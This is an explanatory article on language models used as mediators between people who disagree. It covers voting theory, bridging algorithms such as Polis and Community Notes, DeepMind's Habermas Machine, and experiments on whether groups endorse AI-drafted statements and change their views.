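# Language models as mediators between conflicting human values

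## What does it mean to combine conflicting values, and what can a language model add?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Since the early 2020s, several research groups have used language models to mediate between people who disagree. Participants write down their views on a contested question, and the model turns them into something meant to represent the whole group. In the narrower sense, an AI mediator is a language model system that uses these written views to draft text meant to be acceptable to the group's members. The work draws on the mathematics of voting, the practice of public deliberation, and software that sorts online comments by how widely people support them.

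Abortion is a convenient example because researchers in the field have used it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) surveyed US residents about abortion policy. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when answering divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion.

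### Opinions, preferences and values

An opinion is what a person says about the question in their own words, usually with some reasons. A preference is a comparison between options. For example, someone may prefer a twelve-week limit to a total ban, and a total ban to no limit. Preferences are easy to count, but they don't include reasons.

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation. Being open matters only as a means, while the intimate conversation matters for its own sake, so only the second criterion counts as a value. On abortion, they set aside slogans such as "pro-choice", which they class as rules, and single words such as "freedom", which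 give an adviser very little to act on. Their participants described more concrete values, such as whether the adviser can encourage a woman to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, or help her find people in her life with more experience.

Combining people's values is different from combining their preferences, because two people who disagree about a law may each recognise the other's value as a good one. They may also vote the same way for reasons that would lead them to disagree on the next question.

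### What voting can and cannot do

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into a collective decision. In 1952, Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every possible pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters switch towards an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents this as one of three formal arguments for majority rule.

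When there are three or more options, majority voting may not produce a clear winner. Suppose one voter ranks three bills A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every bill loses to one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He asked for a procedure that takes everybody's ranking of three or more options and returns a ranking for the group, and he set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

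- The procedure works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always returns a proper ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no one person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

Each condition looks modest, but Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five. The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, but most specialists now treat the theorem as a guide to trade-offs and ask which condition to relax. One way out is to collect more than rankings. Arrow thought it meaningless to compare the strength of different people's preferences, while Amartya Sen argued that good collective decisions need that kind of information.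 Language models face the same problem, because a mediator that drafts thirty candidate statements still has to choose among them, and any rule that combines the members' rankings of the drafts into a group ranking gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions.

Language models are supposed to lift a more practical limit, which is that somebody has to fix the options before Arrow's question even arises. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which they describe as offering British voters the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. An arrangement in between might have had far more support than either, but nobody could vote for it. Even participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, allows only combinations of projects that someone has already proposed.

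### Deliberation and its cost

Groups that talk before they vote can write their own options. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly did so when it considered the Eighth Amendment, the part of the constitution that restricted abortion. According to the Assembly's *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens' Assembly on the Eighth Amendment* (2017), members used their final weekend to agree which issues to put on the ballot, agree its precise wording, and then vote. Under the draft ballot paper, they would first vote on whether to keep the article in full, and would move to the next ballot only if a majority voted against that. They later voted 51 to 38 to replace the article with one that gave the Irish parliament explicit authority over the matter.

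The Irish Citizens' Assembly's deliberation on abortion took a chairperson and 99 randomly selected citizens five two-day meetings, according to The Irish Post's *Irish Citizens' Assembly votes overwhelmingly in favour of abortion in Ireland*. A country cannot do this with its whole electorate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty with a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation conflict with one another. Large-scale voting provides participation and equality but not deliberation. A citizens' assembly gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but includes few people. Deliberation can also be slow. The paper describes a public consultation in the United States that took 20 years to produce a widely praised new system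 for allocating donated kidneys.

Running a process as open as an assembly at the scale of an election raises two problems, which Fish and colleagues call unforeseen alternatives and extrapolating preferences. The first is that the best option may be one that nobody listed in advance. The second is that if someone writes a new option partway through, the organisers need a way to estimate how each participant would judge a text they haven't seen.

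### Polis and bridging

Software could already help combine conflicting values before language models arrived. Polis, an open-source web application first developed in 2012, lets participants write the options they vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Polis*. An organiser poses a topic, participants submit short comments, and other participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one comment at a time. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. The software compresses this table into a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, then divides the map into two to five opinion groups. Taiwan's vTaiwan platform used Polis to deliberate on the regulation of Uber and Airbnb, among other questions.

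Polis then looks for comments that all the groups support. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a comment as (1 + number of agree votes) / (2 + number of votes), then multiplies these estimates across the groups. A small group can therefore lower a comment's ranking however large the majority that supports it. Suppose there is a group of 80 and a group of 20, and everyone votes. If all 80 agree with a comment and none of the 20 do, the comment has 80% support overall but scores only about 0.04. A comment that 60% of each group agrees with scores about 0.35.

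This kind of ranking is called bridging. It orders statements by how much support they have across opposed groups, rather than by total votes. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) generalized the idea in *Bridging Systems*, and they insist that the aim is mutual understanding across divides without eliminating disagreement.

The largest experiment with bridging is Community Notes, the system on the social network X through which users attach corrections to misleading posts. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the underlying model, which predicts each rating as a sum:

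predicted rating = a constant + the rater's leniency + the note's helpfulness + (the rater's position × the note's position)

The program estimates these quantities from past ratings. When only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support, so the note's estimated helpfulness is low. The estimate is high when people who usually disagree with each other rate the note highly.

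X switched to this rule from a form of majority voting in February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch. The estimated positions of contributors became less sharply split into two camps, and their ratings of one another divided less cleanly into opposing blocs. But negative ratings rose from 32% to 39% of interactions. It is unclear whether the notes got better. Independent evaluators gave a sample of later notes higher marks on average, but with 160 notes the difference could easily be chance. The study also had no control group, so growth in the number of contributors may explain some of the change. Bridging fairly clearly traded coverage for breadth of support, settling the status of a smaller share of notes than the old rule had.

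Polis and Community Notes have a limit in common. In both, people write every text, and the algorithm only selects. If no participant happens to write the sentence that two camps could both accept, the software cannot supply it. Polis also deals with unseen comments rather crudely, by filling in a missing vote with the average of the votes other people cast on that comment. (This describes the original design. Wright, in seminar slides on Polis, lists a version 2.0 in which a language model writes a report on the results.)

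### What a language model adds

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. After that, there are two main ways to direct the model. One is a prompt, the text a user gives the model as input, which can include instructions, a question and the written opinions of fifty people. The other is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the new behaviour persists across prompts.

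A reward model is trained to predict how much a person will approve of a text. Developers typically collect human judgements about which of several outputs is better, then train the model to give higher scores to the outputs people preferred. Companies that make chatbots use these scores to train the chatbots further, so that they produce text that scores highly. In an AI mediator, the score can estimate how much one particular member of the group would agree with a draft, based on the opinion that member wrote.

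These abilities address the two obstacles fairly directly. A language model can write, so the outcome need not be a text that anyone proposed beforehand. It can also estimate a person's reaction from what that person has written, so the process can compare drafts that no participant has read. Both solutions rely on guesswork, however. The process uses a predicted ranking in place of a ballot the person filled in, so if the prediction is wrong, it counts a vote the person would disown. Social choice theorems do not cover such errors. Fish and colleagues call language models "notoriously impervious to theoretical analysis", so they keep the mathematical guarantees separate from the experiments that test the model's predictions.

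### Three outputs and three aims

Researchers have built systems with three kinds of output. A group statement is a single text meant to express what the members of a group can jointly endorse. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts these. A slate is a small set of statements that together are meant to represent a group, with each statement standing for a share of its members. Fish and colleagues devised a method for producing slates, called generative social choice. A moral graph is a network of short descriptions of values, with arrows that record participants' judgement that one value is wiser than another in a given context. Klingefjord and colleagues proposed it partly because they were dissatisfied with bridging, which in their view means settling for "the fat middle of wisdom".

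"Finding agreement" can refer to three different aims: consensus, compromise and proportional representation. In a consensus, everyone endorses the same text because they accept what it says. On abortion, most people might sign a statement that a woman facing the decision should have accurate medical information, and such a statement can win everyone's support by leaving out what the law should be. In a compromise, people accept a text that none of them thinks best, such as a limit at a certain week of pregnancy, because each side gets part of what it wanted and prefers the settlement to continued conflict. They still disagree, and they may reopen the question when the balance of power shifts. Proportional representation includes different views in proportion to their support, without requiring a common text. If a fifth of the population wants a near-total ban, one statement in a slate of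 five should express that view clearly, even if everyone else rejects it.

A group statement can express a consensus or a compromise, and members' approval ratings do not always show which. A slate of statements is judged by whether each person finds one that fits, so its ratings can be high even if the group is as divided as it was at the start. The moral graph differs somewhat because its participants compare values, which they can do without resolving their disagreement over the law.

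## How does an AI mediator draft one statement for a divided group?

The Habermas Machine builds on an earlier DeepMind system. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked UK residents in groups of four or five to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 drafts of a statement for the group. A second model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and a formula used these predictions to choose one draft.

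### Predicting each person's approval

Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), wrote the drafts. At first the researchers only prompted it. Participants gave each draft two ratings from 1 to 7, one for how much they agreed with it and one for its quality. The researchers then fine-tuned Chinchilla on the drafts rated high for quality. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted the model to keep writing drafts that took different positions.

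The reward model, which scores a draft in the light of one member's opinion, is what allows the system to choose between those positions. Bakker and colleagues trained it on 10,434 pairs of drafts that the same person had rated differently. The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

chance that a person prefers draft X to draft Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

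If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's actual preferences as closely as possible.

For some drafts, the researchers left out one or two members' opinions without telling the participants, so the reward model could learn how people react to a text that ignores them. Members whose opinions were left out agreed with the statement less, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the model was drawing on the opinions it was given, not just writing pleasant paragraphs that anybody would accept.

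### Weighing the worst-off member

At this point each draft has a list of predicted scores, one for each member. A welfare function turns the list into a single number, so that the system can compare drafts. Bakker and colleagues took theirs from a family that economists use:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ is the first member's predicted agreement, u₂ the second's, and so on, and n is the number of members. The parameter α (alpha) sets how much extra weight low scores get. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average, which economists call the utilitarian rule. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. This is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who favoured the arrangement best for the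 worst-off person.

Suppose a group of five has two drafts. Four members would give draft X a 7 and the fifth would give it a 1, while all five would give draft Y a 5.

| Rule | Draft X | Draft Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (average) | 5.8 | 5 | X |
| α = 1 (geometric mean) | 4.7 | 5 | Y |
| α = ∞ (lowest score) | 1 | 5 | Y |

Even the middle setting lets one strong objector sink a draft that four people love.

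Bakker and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the system chose statements under each of these three rules, and no rule did reliably better than the others on its own measure. The only difference larger than chance was that the utilitarian rule's statements did better for the least satisfied member than those of the Rawlsian rule, which is meant to favor that member. The researchers suggest that drafts that score high on average already tend to please dissenters, so the rules would often choose similar statements.

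The training method may be another reason. The reward model learns only from comparisons between drafts for the same person, so adding a constant to all of one person's scores would not change its predictions. Adding the constant also can't change which draft has the highest average score, but it can change which member appears worst off.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model that had only been prompted in more than 70% of comparisons. They also rated the opinions of the other members of their group, and 65% of the time they rated their favourite model statement above their favourite opinion, although the people who wrote those opinions weren't trying to find common ground. About half of the questions initially divided the group, and in 41% of those cases at least one statement got some degree of agreement from every member. These results were strong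 for 2022 but are now mainly of historical interest, because the prompted model had none of the further training that today's chatbots receive.

### The Habermas Machine step by step

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, turned the drafting system into a complete procedure. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. But the members of the group never talk to each other. The machine works like a human mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. For a group of about five people, one question takes some 15 minutes:

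1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. The generator, a language model that reads all the opinions, writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
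5. The members read these winners, then rate and rank them. The same voting rule picks one, this time from the members' real rankings.
6. Each member writes a private critique of that statement.
7. The generator reads the opinions, the statement and the critiques, and writes revised candidates. These go through the same predicted vote and the same real vote.
8. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

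Most of the selection happens before anyone in the group sees a draft. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of finalists in step 5 as four. Each finalist is chosen from 16 drafts, so the generator writes 64 in total, and predicted votes eliminate 60 of them. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that this predicted vote contributed more than any other part of the system to members' approval of the statements.

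The generator is again the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned it on opinions and critiques from earlier rounds, paired with group statements that participants had rated highly for quality. The data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. The reward model is a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. The researchers split participants' rankings into pairs and trained the reward model on them using a Bradley–Terry model. They also trained it to predict whether a participant would rate a statement's quality as high or low.

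Specialised training seems to have mattered more than size. The fine-tuned system did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more modern Google model. That comparison dates from 2024, so it doesn't show whether a current model would still need fine-tuning. Google DeepMind has also published code for building the whole procedure from prompted chatbots.

### How the vote among drafts works

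The Habermas Machine replaced welfare functions with rankings. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues explain that a welfare function has to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which Arrow thought meaningless. It may also reward people who exaggerate, whereas in a ranking, a member who hates a draft can only put it last.

But rankings can run into Condorcet's paradox, which the machine handles with a voting rule devised by Markus Schulze. Suppose seven people rank statements A, B and C:

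- Three people rank them A, B, C.
- Two people rank them B, C, A.
- Two people rank them C, A, B.

Statement A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method traces paths of victories from one statement to another. A path is as strong as its weakest victory, measured by the number of people on the winning side.

A beats B directly with a strength of 5. A loses to C directly, but it can reach C through B, and both victories on that path have 5 supporters, so its strength is also 5. C beats A directly with a strength of 4. B can reach A only through C, with victories of 5 and 4, so that path has a strength of 4. A wins because its strongest path to each rival has a strength of 5, while the strongest path back has a strength of 4.

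The rule in effect overrides the narrowest majority, the four people who prefer C to A. It also violates the last of Arrow's conditions, that the group's ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third. If the generator had never written B, C would have beaten A by 4 to 3. Changing the pool of drafts can therefore change the outcome even when nobody's opinion changes. The Habermas Machine has no mechanism for making the pool diverse, beyond preventing the generator from submitting exactly the same draft twice.

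The researchers chose the Schulze method because it handles near-copies well. A language model that writes 16 drafts may produce several that are nearly the same. If each member voted only for a favourite, the copies would split their supporters' votes and a less popular draft could win. The Schulze method prevents this as long as every voter treats the copies alike.

Chooi and colleagues argue that this property can backfire. If the generator writes 99 neutral statements that the members regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority, the Schulze method treats the election as a contest between two options. The insulting statement then wins if a slight majority prefers it. More generally, they object that the rule lets a slim majority override everyone else, which is poorly suited to finding common ground.

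Their alternative is the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. It gives every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of the voters all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a particular one, that statement cannot win. In the example of the insult, the 49% who object can veto it if they prefer more than 51% of the statements to it, and they prefer 99%.

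In the seven-person example, only A survives the vetoes. The three people who rank C last are 43% of the group, so to block C they must prefer more than 57% of the options to it, and they prefer two of the three. The five people who prefer A to B are 71% of the group, so to block B they must prefer more than 29% of the options to it, and A alone is a third. Too few people object to A to block it. The veto core and the Schulze method both choose A here, but they can differ when a narrow majority supports a text that a large minority detests.

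Chooi and colleagues tested their idea on artificial data. ChatGPT wrote the statements and supplied the preferences of invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well outside the veto core. Asking a language model to write a common-ground statement directly worked well, but much less well when the model was poorly matched to the population. No human judged the statements, so we don't know whether real groups would prefer the results.

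### What approval leaves out

This whole selection process aims for a text that members will approve of. Neither the generator nor the reward model checks whether the text is true. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. In their 2026 paper, they say they deliberately set aside the substance of the opinions to concentrate on combining them fairly. Real citizens' assemblies hear from experts first, but the Habermas Machine's trials had no such phase. The objective doesn't include feasibility either, so a draft that promises better services and lower taxes does worse in the predicted vote only if the members themselves would mark it down.

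The score also doesn't record why somebody approves. In an example from Bakker and colleagues, three participants considered whether to lower the speed limit. One said yes because slower driving would reduce pollution and deaths. The other two thought the limits were mostly fine, though one wanted lower limits in some built-up areas. The model's statement described the current limits as appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement near schools and education about fuel efficiency and pollution. It included the first person's concern about pollution, but as a reason for an education campaign instead of a lower limit.

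People may also approve of a statement for reasons that have little to do with its content. Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why participants preferred their system's statements, which also received more top ratings for quality. If people treat good writing as a sign that they agree, members who write confidently could gain influence over the result. Tessler and colleagues note that members may endorse a statement they partly disagree with because they think the process was fair. Members can also approve a draft because it is vague about the point in dispute.

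### Applying fairness while the text is being written

The Habermas Machine applies a voting rule only to finished drafts. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) instead applies a fairness rule to each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes in one step. Each member is represented by a language model whose prompt contains that member's opinion. This model gives every possible next token a probability, and a high probability counts as approval. A member's score for a whole statement is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The method then searches for the statement with the best score for the least satisfied member, which is the Rawlsian rule again.

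Choosing one token at a time would encourage hedging. Suppose the next word could be "stricter" or "clearer". One member's stand-in gives "stricter" a probability of 60% and another's gives it 5%, while both give "clearer" 20%. The Rawlsian rule picks "clearer" because its lowest probability is higher, even if "stricter" would have led to a qualified sentence that both members liked. Blair and Larson therefore use two programs that look further ahead. One tests short continuations before choosing a token. The other, called beam search, keeps several promising unfinished statements at each step and drops the rest.

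The main test used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. Each statement's score was how improbable it was for the worst-off member's stand-in, so lower was better. Beam search scored 2.87 on average, the best of four ordinary drafts scored 6.35, and a prompted version of the Habermas Machine scored 9.67. But beam search was optimising this measure, and the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, both wrote and scored the statements.

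In the paper's additional experiments, however, writing 50 ordinary drafts and keeping the best one did slightly better than beam search on the original measure. It did clearly better when a different model calculated the measure, and also when GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on the members' behalf. No human rated the generated statements, but Blair and Larson compared the stand-ins' probabilities with real ratings by 42 people from the abortion survey by Fish and colleagues, and describe the correlation as "somewhat low". On this evidence, drafting many statements and choosing carefully is still at least as good as controlling each token.

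The measure may also favour generic text. In a single run with the views of 41 people about Bowling Green, Kentucky, beam search's statement about housing, public transport, mental health, roads and inclusiveness scored 3.29. The prompted Habermas Machine's statement scored worse, at 14.08, but included more specific requests, such as traffic cameras, arts education and tenants' rights.

Blair and Larson's mathematical guarantee applies to a lottery over statements. They choose the probabilities that maximise the product of the members' expected satisfaction. Suppose two members accept only X and a third accepts only Y. If X has probability p, the product is p × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is two thirds. Y therefore has a one-third chance of being chosen, which matches the third member's share of the group. The guarantee is that no set of members could do better by taking its own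 share of the probability and distributing it differently among the statements.

The lottery is fair before the draw, but the one statement drawn may give some members nothing they wanted. Calculating the lottery also requires a list of every possible statement. The demonstration had only 81, because it used artificial texts of four tokens with three options for each token. Blair and Larson prove no comparable guarantee for the search that produces a single statement.

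### Larger groups and absent members

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine on groups of up to five. For 1,000 residents, their 2026 paper proposes a layered process that still needs testing. The machine would write one statement for each of 100 tables of ten people, then combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be harder if a model processed all 1,000 opinions at once. At the upper levels, however, the machine would work only from statements, so a view reduced to half a sentence in most tables' statements could be lost from the final one.

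*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents can deliberate for users who are absent. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join a deliberation, write an opinion for its user, propose a group statement and rank everyone's proposals. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from these rankings. When a new proposal arrives, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents revise them. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

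The agents' opinions tend to resemble one another. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unaided began with the same four words. Unaided opinions averaged 0.745 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. This comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the model's own habits were partly replacing the users' views.

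Low and colleagues also compared ten methods of producing a single statement, including one of their own. They wanted a statement that the agents would recognise as theirs and that a policymaker could act on. No method was best on both criteria, though the judges were two language models and the comparison covered only ten deliberations.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) builds agents for people who haven't taken part. Each agent represents a Swiss lawmaker and draws on that person's legislative record. Agents from the same party deliberate and produce a collective statement, and Gudiño-Rosero examines whether it covers more of the party's internal range of views than official party communications do. Coverage is a different target from approval and is harder to verify, because a party has no single set of preferences to check against, unlike a person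 whose agent can be compared with their stated preferences.

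## Do people endorse the mediator's statements, and do their views move?

The Habermas Machine chooses statements by predicting what a group's members will approve of. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups did approve, and whether taking part changed people's views. They collected data from 5,734 UK adults between January and August 2023. That total includes the 2,473 people whose writing and ratings trained the machine, so each test had fewer participants, from about 200 to 1,700.

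Most people joined through a crowdsourcing website. They usually spent about an hour discussing three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. The researchers registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

### Machine and human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. In each round, the other five saw a group statement from the human mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher in quality.

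The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected participants' ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

A further 155 people who hadn't taken part in the discussions judged the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. The paper's abstract also calls the machine's statements more "unbiased", but the evidence for this is fairly narrow. The raters thought them less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Ratings didn't differ reliably on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising.

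The human mediators came from the same pool as the other participants, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplement. The researchers trained them to write group statements and paid all participants above the living wage. Mediators could also earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, worth up to about half their base pay. They needed several minutes to write a statement, while the machine took seconds.

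The machine narrowly beat motivated amateurs at writing a one-paragraph statement. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the machine had learned from thousands of earlier reactions and chose its statement from 16 drafts. The experiment left out the critique stage, so neither side could revise its statement after hearing objections.

Writing statements is a small part of what professional mediators do. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) found that professionals do a lot of unseen emotional work, improvise in charged situations, and, without formal authority, have to steer people by persuading them and earning their trust. A test in which nobody talks to anyone can't measure these skills. It doesn't even show whether a professional would write a better statement. Tessler and colleagues emphasize the machine's speed and the prospect of using it with much larger groups more than its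 narrow win.

### Do the critiques improve the statement?

In the main experiments, which included the critique stage, three sets of participants (1,692 people in 349 groups) held 1,047 discussions. At the end of each discussion, they chose between the first winning statement and the version revised after their critiques. They preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time.

Another experiment, with 245 people in 50 groups, tested whether people prefer a text simply because they've put work into it. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the statements that people then ranked. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't, again after allowing for length. Since everyone had made the same effort, effort alone can't explain the preference.

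### Do groups become less divided?

Before and after each session, participants rated how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, a 4–1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three sets of groups. When one person in a 3–2 group joins the larger side, the group's score rises by 40 points, so the average would rise by eight points if this happened in one in five discussions and nobody else moved. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set, with similar changes in the other two.

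The measure records only which side people are on, so someone who moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as much as someone who reverses a strong conviction. The researchers also measured views the second time straight after the session, so we don't know whether the changes lasted.

Participants reported no change in their view after 60.3% of discussions, and said it had moved closer to the group's after 30.1%. But when asked what best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion two thirds of the time. So in at least a quarter of cases, a participant reported no change but still preferred the group statement. Perhaps it expressed their existing view better than they had managed to in five minutes.

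Group members might also converge just from learning what the others think, without a mediator. The researchers tested this with 372 people in 75 groups who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from no change. The difference between these groups and the mediated ones was larger than chance would easily explain.

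The effect may not depend on the machine. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's converged to a similar degree, and the LessWrong explainer reports that human and machine mediation raised agreement about equally. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the process of private mediation may be the cause. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the groups that preferred the human's statement had also read the machine's.

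The explainer describes one group that discussed whether voting should be compulsory, in a session that compared several versions of the machine. The first winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. The revised statements changed only small details. By the end, four of the five participants agreed that the government shouldn't fine people for not voting. The fifth had stopped taking part by the critique stage and still disagreed.

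### Where the minority's objections went

About 77% of the discussions in the main experiments began with some disagreement. Of those, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority in 20% to 26%. People's ratings also moved towards the majority's position overall. One worry is that the mediator's statements favor the majority and the minority gives way.

Tessler and colleagues examined this with text embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers (768 in this case), calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they embedded two short statements, one in favour and one against, for instance that taxes should go up and that they shouldn't. They used the line between the two embeddings as a scale and calculated where each opinion and each group statement fell along it.

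The scale is usable but rough. The positions of people's written opinions on it correlated with their own ratings of the issue (a correlation of 0.64), accounting for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. On the scale, 96% of group statements fell between the most extreme opinions in their group.

The researchers then treated each statement as a weighted average of the opinions in the group. In simplified form:

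statement's position = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

Here w is the minority's weight in a statement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the first statement was proportional, at 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. On a scale where the minority's position is 0 and the majority's is 1, the typical statement moved from 0.71 to 0.64.

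The likely explanation is that the first statement suits the majority, the minority objects, and the machine adjusts the text. Together with the preference for revised statements, this is good evidence that the critiques had an effect. It doesn't show which of the minority's arguments the machine included. A statement can move along the scale because it adopts a demand from the minority, or because it states the majority's view less firmly, which may only make it vaguer. The outside ratings can't show which happened, because the raters judged statements from the experiment that had no critique stage.

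The final statement reflected more of the minority's views, even though participants' own views shifted, on balance, towards the majority. A dissenter could therefore see more of their view in the statement and still end up more isolated in the group.

### A representative sample of the UK

People who do paid tasks online may not resemble the wider public. The researchers therefore worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects members for citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. This virtual assembly met for three weekly one-hour sessions. Members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and agreement within groups rose by a similar amount.

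Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
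| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions by 2050 | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the changes on prisons and asylum. The other three only just passed the usual statistical test, and with nine questions tested this way, there is a 37% chance that at least one would pass by luck even if nothing had changed. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the underlying change in people's ratings could be due to chance.

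Views on Brexit didn't move. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives the question as whether the UK should apply to rejoin the European Union. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a report on a public talk by two of the researchers, Tessler said deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected. This is a serious limit for a tool meant for divided groups, but it also suggests the tool doesn't simply talk people out of their convictions.

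Most of the shifts in the table favour positions usually associated with the left, which could reflect the language model's own leanings. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no reliable relationship and took this as evidence against bias as the cause. But their estimate was slightly positive and rather imprecise, so a modest influence remains possible. The test also compares the machine's statements with the opinions in each group, so it could miss bias in the choice of arguments that doesn't change a statement's overall position.

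### Persuasion, conformity or learning?

The experiment in which people only read one another's opinions rules out several simple explanations of the convergence. Answering the same question twice, spending an hour thinking about politics, and reading what four other people believed were not enough to produce it, even though reading those opinions would usually show a person which side was in the majority.

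However, that comparison changed several things at once, any of which could have affected the result. Participants in the control groups read short, unedited paragraphs by amateurs. Participants in the mediated groups read longer statements, written by a model trained to write well and presented as their group's view, and then wrote critiques of them.

Fluent writing may persuade people whatever it says, and the outside raters did find the machine's statements clearer and more informative. But groups converged no less when they preferred an amateur's statement, which suggests that prose quality isn't the only cause. A cleaner test would give some groups a polished version of each member's opinion, with no attempt to reconcile them, but none of the experiments did this.

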